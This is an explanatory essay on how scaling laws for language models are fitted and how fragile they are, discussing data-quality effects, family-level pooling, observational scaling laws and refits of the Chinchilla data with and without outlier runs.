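Families A and B differ by a constant 10 points, which an analyst could subtract. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined whether differences in training text can be corrected for as simply. They built QualityPajama, a collection of 23 datasets derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They made 14 by filtering, such as removing duplicates or garbled text, and nine by having a language model rewrite pages as clearer prose, textbook chapters or questions and answers. They trained over 100 models on each dataset, more than 2,000 in all, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and studied the laws fitted to each dataset.

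All five parameters of the Chinchilla equation, including the exponents, changed with the dataset. The best number of tokens per model parameter varied by orders of magnitude. The ranking of the datasets also depended on scale, so a filter that gave the lowest loss for small models might not do so for large ones. Cleaning the text had no consistent effect on the fitted law. One exponent rose when the team removed offensive pages but fell when it removed garbled ones.

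If datasets have different exponents, subtracting a constant from each dataset's losses won't put them on one curve. With a data exponent of 0.25, ten times as many tokens cut the data penalty by 44%. With an exponent of 0.35, they cut it by 55%, so the two curves separate or cross as the data grow. A pooled fit produces a single exponent between the two, and its value depends on which dataset supplied the larger models.

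Some of the variation that Ardalani and colleagues found probably comes from the fitting itself. Across the filtered datasets, each coefficient was strongly correlated with its exponent (rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.96), as also happens when a fit can't separate their effects. The axis in the team's plot of irreducible loss extends down to 10^−45, which is implausibly close to zero for human text. The individual exponents are therefore less reliable than the broader finding that a dataset's advantage changes with scale.

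The results also depended on the text used for evaluation. When the team ranked the 14 filtered datasets by any one parameter, the rankings agreed only moderately across evaluation texts, with average correlations between 0.32 and 0.46. Rankings of the rewritten datasets were more consistent, at 0.54 to 0.91.

### What published papers leave out

An analyst could try to correct for these differences if developers reported them, but Li and colleagues found that many papers on scaling laws omit the necessary details. Of the 51 papers they surveyed, 11 did not describe the training procedure, 22 did not describe the evaluation, and 23 did not describe the curve-fitting procedure. Fifteen did not explain the method for counting parameters or training compute.

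The missing counts are a serious problem, since leaving a single layer out of the count moved Porian and colleagues' exponent by 0.13. If the architecture is public, an analyst can redo the count. Tuning is harder to reconstruct, because an analyst can't tell from the final loss how many learning rates the developer tried or whether the warmup was too long for the model.

The survey counts papers, not training runs, and six of the 51 papers did not quantify a scaling law, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well published runs are reported. Many of the papers describe controlled suites, and they evidently report these no better than other runs. But a team that fits its own runs knows how it trained and counted them, even if it never publishes the details, while someone who collects runs from 40 teams has only what those teams wrote down.

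### A law for one recipe

The main objection is that a law fitted to controlled runs may hold only for the recipe used in those runs. Marin Community acknowledges that Delphi's models learned mostly from English web text and were not trained further to follow instructions. The recipe is also designed to reach the lowest loss at a given training budget, whereas many developers train smaller models for longer to make them cheaper to use. Ardalani and colleagues found that a different filter can change the law, so an accurate Delphi forecast is little help in predicting another developer's next model.

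A developer may be unable to keep its recipe even if it wants to. C4, one of the datasets that Gadre and colleagues used, contains 138 billion tokens. A model with 1.4 billion parameters would exhaust it at about 100 tokens per parameter. A longer run would have to repeat text or add a new source, and the smaller runs used to fit the law provide no data on the effect of either.

Defenders of controlled suites can reply that a team can test transfer by repeating a suite with one ingredient changed and checking which parts of the law still hold. Porian and colleagues tuned their optimizer only on RefinedWeb, but the same settings gave an exponent of 0.518 on OpenWebText2, compared with 0.497 on RefinedWeb. DeepMind's first two approaches had given 0.50 and 0.49 with a different architecture and different text.

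Not all results agree. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed the higher value to the dataset's quality. Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek had to repeat data, because OpenWebText2 holds only about 30 billion tokens. Another suite of runs, with and without repetition, could settle the question, whereas a pooled fit would average the two results.

Pooling doesn't produce a law for every recipe either. Suppose developers introduce a third family, C, which scores 10 points higher than family B at equal compute. At 10^27 FLOPs, family C would score 80 and family B would score 70, so the pooled line's prediction of 77 would be 3 points too low for C and 7 points too high for B. An analyst who knows that each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points and a new recipe adds 10 can forecast both scores. The pooled line is right only if better recipes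 add exactly 7 points to family B's score by then.

Controlled suites can supply the 5 points. Estimating the 10 points requires comparing recipes at equal compute, which a single-recipe suite can't do alone. The comparison can come from training models with both recipes or from modelling the differences among published families.

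## Keeping all runs but modelling their differences

An analyst can keep every published run and add terms to the scaling equation for differences between them, such as model family or training text. The analyst can also choose runs by how much each is likely to reduce the forecast's uncertainty. Both approaches make the choice between all runs and a few less strict, but they have trouble with unreported differences.

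### A separate intercept for each family

The simplest version gives each family its own level and all families a common slope:

score = a_f + b · log₁₀ C

Here a_f is the intercept of family f, and b is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in compute. To estimate b, the analyst subtracts each family's average score and average log compute from those of its models, then fits one line to the differences. In the earlier two-family example, family A averages 35 points at 10^22 FLOPs and family B averages 55 points at 10^24. After the subtraction, the two families coincide, because each has one model at its average, one 5 points below it with a tenth of the compute, and one 5 points above it with ten times the compute. The line through them rises 5 points per tenfold increase, compared with 8 for the pooled line, and the 10-point gap between the recipes becomes the difference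 between the two intercepts.

The correction makes the slope less precise, because comparisons between families no longer help to estimate it. If each score had 1 point of noise, the standard error of the slope would rise from 0.32 to 0.50 points. That increase is worth accepting to remove a bias of 3 points, but not if the recipes hardly differ. A family with only one model adds nothing to the slope estimate, because the model's distance from its family's average is zero.

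The fit also can't supply an intercept for a family that doesn't exist yet. Once a developer has trained one model with the new recipe, that model's score sets the intercept, so any noise in the score carries over to every forecast for that family.

The riskier assumption is that all families share one slope. Ardalani and colleagues found that the exponents changed with the training text. If so, each family needs its own slope, but most families have too few models to estimate one well.

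### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a standard statistical compromise between one slope for all families and a separate slope for each. It draws each family's slope towards the common one, and draws it further when the family's own estimate is less certain. Suppose the true slopes vary among families with standard deviation τ around a mean μ, and the data of family f alone give a slope b_f with standard error s_f. The partially pooled slope is

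w_f · b_f + (1 − w_f) · μ, where w_f = τ² / (τ² + s_f²).

For example, let μ be 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, τ be 1 point, and the noise in each score be 2 points. Suppose a family has three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before. The standard error of its slope is 1.41 points, so its own slope gets a weight of one third. If that slope is 8, the partially pooled slope is 6, and the forecast gain at 1,000 times the compute is 18 points instead of 24. With seven models at the same spacing, the standard error is 0.38 points, and a slope of 8 moves only to 7.6.

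Setting τ to zero gives every family the common slope, and a very large τ gives separate fits. The dispute over pooling is therefore partly about the size of τ. An analyst can estimate τ² by subtracting the average squared standard error of the fitted slopes from their variance across families. But a variance calculated from five families has a standard error of about 70% of its value, and even with 21 families the standard error is about 30%. So with few families, the forecast depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about τ.

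The formula also treats the families as draws from one population, in no particular order. If newer recipes scale better, it will pull the slope of the newest family, usually the one forecasters care about most, back towards the slopes of older families.

### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, modelled the differences between 21 model families, using 77 public models. They let both the slope and the intercept vary by family, but assumed that all families share one relation between general capability and performance on a new task.

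They began with each model's scores on standard benchmarks of skills such as general knowledge, commonsense reasoning, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few numbers can summarize all the scores. Principal component analysis computes these numbers by finding the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together accounted for about 97%, and the team used them as the capability measures S_m of model m.

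Within each family, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S_m ≈ θ_f · log C_m + ν_f

The slope θ_f and intercept ν_f describe how efficiently family f turns compute into capability. The lines they define explained over 90% of the variation in the first component within families whose models had comparable recipes.

The last step links capability to accuracy on a new task:

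accuracy ≈ σ(β · S_m + α)

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so accuracy can stay near zero, rise quickly and then level off. The parameters β and α are the same for every family, so all 77 models can be used to fit one curve. The equation doesn't contain compute, so the fit can include models such as GPT-4, whose developer has not disclosed how much compute it used.

The family lines let researchers express any model's capability as the compute that a reference family would need to match it. In the two-family example, family B's model at 10^23 FLOPs scores 50 points, and family A would need 10^25 FLOPs to reach that score. Ruan and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 as their reference family.

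To test the method, they fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and predicted the other 30. The tasks included some on which earlier research had found sudden jumps in ability with scale, such as unscrambling words. The capability measures predicted the larger models' performance much more accurately than training compute did. In a separate test on two benchmarks of AI agents, they held out the top-scoring tenth of models and predicted GPT-4's results well from weaker models. But compute also gave reasonable predictions on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, perhaps because averaging over many tasks removed much of the noise.

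However, the comparison with compute overstates the method's advantage. A developer knows a model's training compute before training it, but can measure its benchmark scores only afterwards. The predictions for the 30 larger models used those models' actual benchmark scores. To forecast an untrained model, an analyst must first extend its family's line to the planned compute, and any error in that step carries into the predicted accuracy. The tests therefore support the shared link between capability and performance on new tasks more strongly than they support forecasts from compute.

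The team also guarded against overfitting by publishing its fitted equations in May 2024 and testing them on 20 models released over the next four months. These included a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters, far larger than any used for fitting. The predictions tracked the new results on tasks where performance supposedly jumps. They were somewhat off for grade-school math problems without worked reasoning, but still better than predictions from compute. This is good evidence that the link carries over to slightly newer models. However, the tests cover only a short period, and because Ruan and colleagues relied mostly on basic prompting methods, they offer little evidence about models that use much more compute when answering.

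They also showed that a few well-chosen models can replace the full set. An analyst who wants to study a new task must run every model on it, which is expensive. The team searched all combinations of whole families within a fixed number of models for the one that minimized

Tr(SᵀS (S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹),

where S holds the capability measures of all the models and S_M holds those of the chosen ones. For a linear fit with equal, independent noise, this quantity is proportional to the expected squared error of predictions across the full set. It is small when the chosen models differ widely in the same directions as the full set. Twelve of the 47 models were enough to reproduce the main predictions, while random selections did much worse even with 16 or 20 models. The rule never looks at results on the new task, so an analyst can't use it to drop models that contradict the expected answer.

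### What a family label leaves out

A family label captures only what the family's models have in common. If a developer trains its larger models on better data, the family's slope will include the benefit of that data and so overstate the effect of scale. In the two-family example, a 2-point improvement to family B's largest model alone would raise the family's slope from 5 to 6. An intercept for family B can't remove this bias, because it shifts all of the family's models by the same amount.

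Some published model families mix training recipes. Falcon's 40-billion-parameter model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, and its 180-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion. Ruan and colleagues grouped GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX together, although these are separately named designs. They acknowledge that their method doesn't account for differences within families.

Some unreported differences also look like efficiency. Microsoft's Phi models seem unusually capable for their compute, probably because the estimate leaves out the compute used to generate Phi's training text with other models. Leaked benchmark questions have a similar effect. If a family's training text contains the answers, its capability measures rise, but its performance on a new task may not. The shared link will then overestimate the family's accuracy on that task.

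Another problem is that seven of the 21 families have only one or two models. One model isn't enough to estimate a slope, and a line through two models always fits perfectly, so it provides no estimate of the noise. Partial pooling sensibly gives these families nearly the common slope, but the forecast for each is then mostly a forecast for the average family.

Even a large model family may vary compute only by changing model size. All eight Pythia models in the collection trained on 300 billion tokens, and all eight OPT models on 180 billion. If an analyst fits the Chinchilla equation to the final losses of such families and gives each family its own intercept, the intercepts absorb every difference in the amount of data, so the fit can't estimate the data exponent β.

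### Using the training text instead of the label

When developers report the make-up of their training text, an analyst can include it in the scaling-law equation. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis did this in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) for 52 public models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. They sorted each model's training text into eight domains, including web pages, books, code and mathematics. Thirty of the models came from DataDecide, a suite that includes models trained without code, mathematics or another source.

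Their basic law multiplies the data penalty B/D^β by a factor for each domain,

(u_k · D)^(−γ_k · u_k),

where u_k is the share of the text that comes from domain k. Collecting the powers of D shows that the data exponent becomes β + Σ u_k γ_k. A domain with a positive γ_k makes the loss on a given benchmark fall faster as data grow. For HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the team estimated γ at 0.47 for code and 1.34 for mathematics. A text with 20% code and 5% mathematics would therefore add about 0.16 to the exponent. (The team converted all results to a common scale based on rank, so these exponents aren't comparable with Chinchilla's.)

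The team tested the law by cross-validation, fitting it to four fifths of the models at a time and predicting the rest. Knowing the training text helped most on programming:

| Benchmark | Variation left unexplained by the plain law | Left unexplained by the domain-aware law |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 59% | 8% |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 80% | 12% |

On both benchmarks, the typical error fell by a factor of about 2.6. This is a large gain, but the test is easier than forecasting a new family because the held-out models usually had close relatives in the fit. For example, all eight Pythia models share one mixture, so a fit that includes seven of them already includes the eighth's mixture. The mixtures also vary less than eight domains might suggest, since two combinations of domain shares account for 95% of their variation. With so little variety, the coefficients may partly reflect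 which family a model belongs to.

The data are much less informative about model size and total tokens. Developers usually train larger models on more tokens, and across the 52 models the correlation between log N and log D was 0.62, so an improvement from one can look like an improvement from the other. When Hamidieh and colleagues varied the size exponent α between 0.4 and 0.9, the best value of β changed by a factor of about ten with almost no effect on the quality of the fit. The correlation alone seems too weak to explain this, because in an ordinary linear regression it would widen the standard errors by only 28%. The rest probably comes from the form of the equation, since A, B and the irreducible loss can also adjust. Domain shares were nearly unrelated to model size, so the estimates of γ were much more stable. A collection like this can help developers choose training text, but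 it is a poor guide to dividing compute between model size and data.

The team warns that its coefficients are associations and don't establish that a domain causes an improvement. Developers who include more code may also filter their text better or tune their models more carefully, and the coefficient for code would then include part of those effects. To check, the team trained new models with 30 million and 150 million parameters on the mixtures that the law predicted to be best and worst for three benchmarks. The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons. But an equal mixture of all domains beat the predicted best in one case and lost to the predicted worst in another. The law thus ordered the extreme mixtures correctly but didn't reliably rank less extreme ones, and the experiment covered only very small models.

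### Choosing the next run

Developers who can train new models can also choose each run for what it would add to the forecast. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that surveyed 51 papers, introduces a method for this called SL². The user supplies an equation, a list of affordable runs with their costs, and the larger runs whose results the law should predict.

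After each run, SL² refits the equation from many starting points and keeps several parameter settings that fit well. Its measure of uncertainty has two parts: the uncertainty around each of these fits, and the disagreement between their predictions for the larger runs. For every run still on the list, the method estimates how much the result would reduce the total, on average over the results it considers possible. It then picks the run with the highest value of

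expected reduction in uncertainty / cost^0.4.

With this exponent, a run that costs 100 times as much must reduce uncertainty about 6.3 times as much to be equally attractive. This approach targets the ambiguity that Mlodozeniec and Frei found among curves that fit almost equally well. If one curve has a high irreducible loss and another a low one, SL² favors an affordable run where their predictions differ.

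The team tested SL² on 65 scaling laws in eight groups, using runs other researchers had already completed. Each run's result was hidden until the method selected that run. For six groups, the final budget was 10% of the cost of all the available runs. For the other two, whose runs differed less in cost, it was 50%. The table gives the average accuracy on the larger runs across the eight groups, measured by R². An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average result.

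| Runs used in the fit | Average R² on the larger runs |
|---|---|
| All available runs | 0.71 |
| Runs chosen by SL² | 0.79 |
| Runs chosen by a classical method that relies on a single best fit | 0.77 |
| Random runs at the same budget | 0.34 |
| Most expensive half of the runs | 0.61 |
| Cheapest half of the runs | 0.32 |

On average, SL² predicted slightly better than a fit to all runs, using a tenth to a half of the compute. Most of this benefit comes from choosing runs with the forecast in mind, since the classical method did almost as well. SL² also predicted better than a fit to the half of the runs that used the most compute, so its advantage doesn't come simply from avoiding small models. Li and colleagues attribute the poorer result from fitting all runs to errors in the equation. When no parameter values fit every scale, runs that follow a different trend can pull the curve away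 from the large runs.

The savings depend on the problem. For laws that predict loss from learning rate and batch size as well as scale, the average R² was only 0.22 at the final budget, compared with 0.04 from fitting all the runs. In one example from this group, SL² found nearly the best settings for a 1-billion-parameter model with 1% of the budget. But the group's average R² at that budget was −0.66, so a developer shouldn't expect the same success from every law.

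SL² also relies on the equation that the user supplies. Its score measures uncertainty about the parameters, so a run that only tests whether the equation has the right form gets no credit. The team warns that the method may be unreliable if performance changes abruptly at a scale beyond the runs a developer can afford. A developer can reduce this risk by reserving part of the budget for runs that test the equation, even when SL² ranks them low.

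## How far a few training runs move a scaling law

A handful of runs can change a fitted law as much as an error in the fitting code. The Chinchilla runs are the best-documented case, because several teams have refitted them with different points left out. Dropping five of the 245 recovered runs changes one fitted constant by a factor of six but barely changes the predicted loss for an ordinary model.

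### Five runs in the Chinchilla data

DeepMind published the losses of its individual runs only as plots. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 runs from a scatter plot in which each point's position shows the model's size and training compute, and its color shows the loss. They converted the plot into a format that lists the coordinates and color of every point, then matched each color to the plot's color scale. The scale has 256 colors, so they could read each loss only to within about 0.01, or 0.4% of a loss of 2.5.

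Five runs at about 10^19 FLOPs stood out, with losses up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute. They also have the fewest tokens per parameter in the data, all below 0.4, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. At 10^19 FLOPs, a ratio that low means a model with at least 2 billion parameters trained on at most 0.8 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain the high losses. They left the five runs out of their main fit and included them in a second one. The table gives both fits, with standard errors in parentheses.

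| | Published fit | Refit without the five runs | Refit with the five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | over 400 | 240 | 245 |
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.044) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.018) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.054) |
| a, as printed | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) | 0.512 (0.032) |
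| a, calculated from α and β above | 0.456 | 0.513 | 0.567 |

The last two rows disagree about a, the exponent for the best model size, in the fit with all 245 runs. Besiroglu and colleagues print 0.512, the same value as without the five runs, but their α and β give 0.452/0.797, or 0.567. The printed value is probably an error. Czech and colleagues fitted the 217 recovered runs below 10^21 FLOPs and got values of a between 0.557 and 0.567. They describe excluding runs only by compute, so they presumably kept the five runs.

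Keeping the five runs in the fit therefore changes the exponent a by about 11%, much less than the 24% rise in β or the sixfold rise in B.

### Why some parameters move more than others

The Huber loss, which limits the pull of points far from the curve, did little here to protect the fit from outliers. Errors in reading the colors can exceed its threshold of 0.001, so many ordinary runs probably also exceed it, and an outlier pulls on the curve about as hard as they do.

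The five runs matter more because they had so little training data that the data penalty, B/D^β, makes up a large part of their predicted loss. A small change in β therefore changes their predicted loss several times as much as that of a run with 100 billion tokens. Fitting the five runs more closely requires a steeper data penalty, which rises from 1.49 to 1.62 at 0.4 billion tokens and falls from 0.20 to 0.13 at 100 billion. A higher irreducible loss offsets most of this decrease for the longer runs. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, both fits predict a loss of 2.63.

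B is so unstable because it is the data penalty for a model trained on a single token, while the actual runs used billions. Estimating B therefore means extending the curve back by nine or ten orders of magnitude. If the penalty at 10^10 tokens stays fixed, raising β by one standard error (0.054) multiplies B by 10^0.54, or about 3.5.

This also explains why the standard error of B is five times B. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated standard errors by bootstrapping, which means they drew runs at random from the data, with replacement, and refitted the law to each new sample. Some samples contain the five outliers only once or twice in total, and others eight or nine times. β rises and falls with that count, and B changes exponentially with β, so a few samples with very large values of B dominate its standard error.

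The exponent a is steadier because β appears in both the numerator and the denominator of β/(α+β). Near α = β, a 10% change in β changes a by only about 5%. The other exponent, α, hardly moved because models with billions of parameters have a small size penalty and so provide little information about how quickly that penalty shrinks with size. If the five outliers had been tiny models trained on a lot of text, α would probably have moved instead.

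Leaving the five runs out is reasonable for planning a large model, because nobody would plan one with 0.4 tokens per parameter. It is harder to justify for a law meant to cover every combination of model size and amount of data. The high losses could come from faulty runs or from an equation that fails when data are scarce, and the fit alone doesn't show which.

### Errors in the original fit

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the difference between DeepMind's published law and the refits to two mistakes in fitting and reporting. Both mistakes would have occurred with any selection of runs, so the outliers do not explain the difference.

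The first problem was rounding. The paper gives β as 0.28, but comments in its source files give 0.2849. At 10^11 tokens, the rounded exponent makes the data penalty about 13% too large. Using the unrounded value closes 87% of the gap in log-likelihood between the published law and the best fit to the 240 runs. Log-likelihood measures how probable the observed losses are under a given law.

The second mistake was in the numerical search. DeepMind's code averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of adding them, which made the loss so small that the search stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The published fit implies an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. The completed search gives about 20, which agrees with the team's other two approaches and the ratio it used. Li and colleagues found that the starting point also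 matters on these data. When they started their search from the published fit, it barely moved, but a search from a full grid of starting points found a closer fit.

The same fault made DeepMind's result look far too certain. Its reported interval for a ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated an 80% interval about 50 times wider. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 runs (50² × 240).

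Completing the search raised β by 0.081 from its unrounded published value, and keeping the five outliers raises it by another 0.086. So five runs, 2% of the data, change this exponent about as much as the faulty search did. An analyst comparing two different exponents can't tell from the values alone whether the data or the code caused the difference.

### A second extraction of the data

The data for the 245 runs were read from colors in a plot, so reading errors might partly explain the wide interval for a. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, checked this with another plot from the Chinchilla paper, in which a point's height gives its loss. They could therefore read the loss from the coordinates stored in the file instead of matching colors. Their program recovered 115 runs. Its accuracy depends mainly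 on the axis labels, which usually allow three or four significant figures.

Their refit gave a value of a near 0.50, with a confidence interval about 0.045 wide. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a similar width of 0.05, so inaccurate color readings probably did not cause the wide interval. Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow published interval by starting every bootstrap search from the same finished fit, which made the parameters barely move from one sample to the next.

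This extraction is good evidence about the uncertainty in a, but weaker evidence about the outliers. The 115 runs are fewer than half of the recovered data, and Sun and Xiao don't compare fits with and without the shortest runs. Their interval covers only the uncertainty from resampling these runs. The fit with all 245 runs gives 0.567, well outside that interval, so the choice of runs can matter more than the interval suggests.

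### Removing badly placed points from IsoFLOP curves

The five outliers affected a fit to the whole loss equation. Selection can matter even more in Approach 2, which relies on the lowest point of a parabola fitted at each compute budget. Czech and colleagues examined what happens when the trained models are not centered on the true optimum. They rarely are, because the team training them doesn't know the optimum beforehand.

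If every set of models is centered away from the optimum by the same factor, only the height of the line relating best model size to compute is wrong, as with the parabola's own bias. But if the models are well centered at small budgets and drift away from the optimum at large ones, the slope is wrong too, and the error grows as the line is extended. Czech and colleagues simulated a drift that reached a factor of three at the largest budget. When α and β also differed by a factor of three, the estimate of the optimal number of tokens at 10^24 FLOPs was off by up to 35%.

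They then developed a filter for real data based on the shape of each IsoFLOP curve. After removing near-duplicate model sizes, they found the lowest point of each parabola and its distance to the nearer end of the tested range. They dropped points more than 2.5 times that distance from the minimum. They also flagged points that didn't fit a smooth curve through their neighbors. Finally, they dropped any budget whose parabola opened downwards or curved too little to distinguish from a straight line, and any budget left with fewer than six points.

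To measure the effect, Czech and colleagues calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the Approach 2 estimate. Suppose a developer trains the recommended model with compute budget C and reaches loss L. If the best possible model would reach L with a smaller budget C′, the waste is C − C′. The team calculated C′ from a loss equation fitted to all the unfiltered runs by Approach 3.

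| Data | Budget assumed, in FLOPs | Waste before filtering | Waste after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3.8×10^25 | 6.5% | negligible |
| Chinchilla | 5.8×10^23 | 37.9% | 12.5% |

For Llama 3, the unfiltered parabolas overestimated the best number of training tokens by about 60%. The 6.5% waste would cost about $1.4 million (90% interval $412,000 to $2.9 million). Removing off-center points and budgets with weak curvature produced nearly all of the improvement. In a simulation with ideal data from the Llama 3 equation and a threefold drift, the waste was only 0.2%, so most of the problem seems to come from where the real points lie, and little from fitting a parabola to a nearly symmetric curve.

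These figures measure how far Approach 2 disagrees with Approach 3, not how much compute Meta or DeepMind actually lost. The benchmark assumes that the Chinchilla equation is correct and that its fit to the unfiltered runs is accurate. The second assumption is doubtful for Chinchilla. Under the refit that kept the five short runs, Chinchilla's actual 20 tokens per parameter would count as wasting about 12% of its compute, close to the 12.5% that remained after filtering. Some of that 12.5% may therefore come from outliers in the benchmark and not from Approach 2.

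Approach 2 is also less precise than Approach 3 when neither is biased. In simulations with equal exponents and well-centered models, Czech and colleagues found that the variance of its estimated exponent was about eight times higher. An analyst who uses Approach 2 has more reason to check individual points than one who fits the whole equation, who may not need this filter.

### Refits with whole groups of runs removed

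Li and colleagues tested the effect of removing whole groups of runs instead of single outliers. They used the reconstructed Chinchilla data, runs from Porian's team, and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They report most results as plotted curves, so the direction of each change is clearer than its exact size.

Keeping only models with up to about 100 million parameters sharply shifted the predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters, as one would expect from a shorter range of scales. The cut on tokens per parameter is more worrying because it pulled the fitted optimum towards the ratios that remained. A developer who trains only near the ratio it already believes is best may get that ratio back from the fit.

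In the learning-rate refits described earlier, fitting the law to runs at a single fixed rate distorted it, but fitting it to the full mix of good and bad rates surprisingly did not. The best rate fell from 0.004 for the 12-million-parameter models to 0.001 for the 1-billion-parameter models, so no single rate was best at every size.

Including checkpoints from the middle of training brought the fitted laws closer to Chinchilla's. Li and colleagues got similar results whether they left out the first 10%, 20% or 50% of each run. But closeness to the published Chinchilla law is a poor measure of accuracy, because that law came from an unfinished search.

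### The Gemstones models

McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran a larger experiment for *Gemstones*, training 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, each on 350 billion tokens. They varied width and depth separately, whereas most scaling studies keep the two in a nearly fixed proportion. They saved over 4,000 checkpoints and fitted the exponent a to different selections of them.

Their version of Approach 1 plots loss against compute, draws a curve under all the points, and fits a line to the few models that touch the curve. Their version of Approach 3 fits the Chinchilla equation to all the selected checkpoints.

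| Checkpoints used | a, Approach 1 | a, Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All from the main runs | 0.458 | 0.697 |
| First 100 billion tokens only | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| After 120 billion tokens only | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| Separate runs at half the learning rate | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| Separate runs with the learning rate lowered to zero at the end | 0.597 | 0.699 |

Under Approach 1, the selection changes a from 0.458 to 0.799. With 100 times more compute, the optimal model is about 8 times larger under the first value and about 40 times larger under the second. The higher value comes from keeping only the later checkpoints. By then even the 2-billion-parameter models had trained on at least 60 tokens per parameter, so probably no model was still too large for its data. The best model at each budget would then be the largest one that had reached 120 billion tokens. Its size grows in proportion to compute,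 which pushes a towards 1. More late checkpoints would not help, because the selection has removed the runs on one side of the optimum.

The runs in the last two rows stopped at about 100 or 110 billion tokens, so it is fairer to compare them with the fit to the first 100 billion tokens than with the fit to everything. On that comparison, halving the learning rate changes a by 0.014 under Approach 1. Lowering the rate at the end of training changes it by 0.098, so most of that shift comes from the training method, not the shorter runs.

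Approach 3 varied much less, from 0.674 to 0.752, but its estimates could still be wrong. The two approaches differ by 0.24 when given all the main runs, so at most one of them can be close to the truth. Approach 1 depends on a few models at the lower edge of the data, so small changes to the data can easily shift its estimate. Approach 3 uses every checkpoint, including those of unusually wide or deep models, which the equation treats as ordinary models of the same size.

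McLeish and colleagues also matched five Gemstones models to Chinchilla models of similar size, shape and number of training tokens, then refitted both datasets by Approach 3 using only the matched models.

| Data | a from the full data | a from the five matched models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemstones | 0.697 | 0.632 |
| Chinchilla | 0.513 | 0.612 |

The matching changed both estimates and narrowed the gap between the two datasets from 0.18 to 0.02, although different teams had trained the models on different text. This suggests that much of the original gap came from which sizes, shapes and training lengths each team had included. The closer agreement could also be partly luck, since a fit to five models is uncertain. Choshen and colleagues considered five models safe for predicting a loss, but here five were too few to estimate a precisely. Cutting the Chinchilla data to five models moved the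 exponent by 0.10, about twice as much as keeping the five outliers did.

### Errors that leave the law almost unchanged

Other changes to the Chinchilla data have much less effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compares the parameter counts reported in DeepMind's paper with those a standard formula gives for the architectures listed beside them. The two differ for all 50 models, by 3.6% to 15.2%. A modified formula reproduces 44 of the 50 reported counts.

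They refitted the law with each of the three sets of sizes. None of the five parameters changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. The lack of a significant change is weak evidence that a constant like B is stable, because its standard error is over half its value even without the outliers. The stable ratio is more informative because it is what developers use.

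The law still holds despite these errors because they are roughly proportional. If an analyst multiplies every model size by a constant c, replacing A with A·c^α gives the same predictions, and α stays the same. With α near 0.35, a 15% overcount raises A by about 5%. The best number of tokens per parameter changes somewhat, but the errors don't make it rise or fall with compute.

Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately altered the model sizes to see what would change the result. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters, up to about 40 million, gave values of α from 0.20 to 0.48. With β held at 0.366, a would fall from 0.65 to 0.43 across that range. Forty million parameters is nearly the size of the smallest Chinchilla model but only 0.25% of the largest, so the error bends the curve at the small end. Making small models seem smaller and large ones larger also changed α. Random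 errors mainly made the estimates less certain.

Teams make this kind of additive error in practice when they leave embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary, out of a model's size. These parameters make up a larger share of small models than of large ones. Li and colleagues found that leaving them out substantially changed the law fitted to the runs of Porian's team.

These tests suggest that Chinchilla's recommendation is robust to one type of error. They don't contradict the Gemstones results, since Schaeffer and colleagues altered the recorded model sizes and did not compare selections of runs. The two studies agree that the exponent a changes when an error grows or shrinks with scale, while an error that affects every scale equally is absorbed into a constant. This is also why a constant off-center error is less harmful than a drift, and why a balanced set of bad learning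 rates had so little effect.

### Which conclusions depend on the selection

The five Chinchilla outliers matter more for some questions than for others. The following values come from putting the printed parameters of the two refits into the loss equation.

| Quantity | Without the five runs | With the five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a 1-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens | 2.63 | 2.63 |
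| Loss of Chinchilla | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| Best model size at Chinchilla's compute | 73 billion | 124 billion |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute | 18 | 6 |
| Compute needed to reach a loss of 2.0, in FLOPs | 2.5×10^23 | 9.8×10^23 |

Predictions are safest within the range of the data. Different sets of parameters can fit the same runs because errors in the parameters offset each other there, and they do so only gradually less outside that range. Even at Chinchilla's scale, the predicted losses differ by about 2%.

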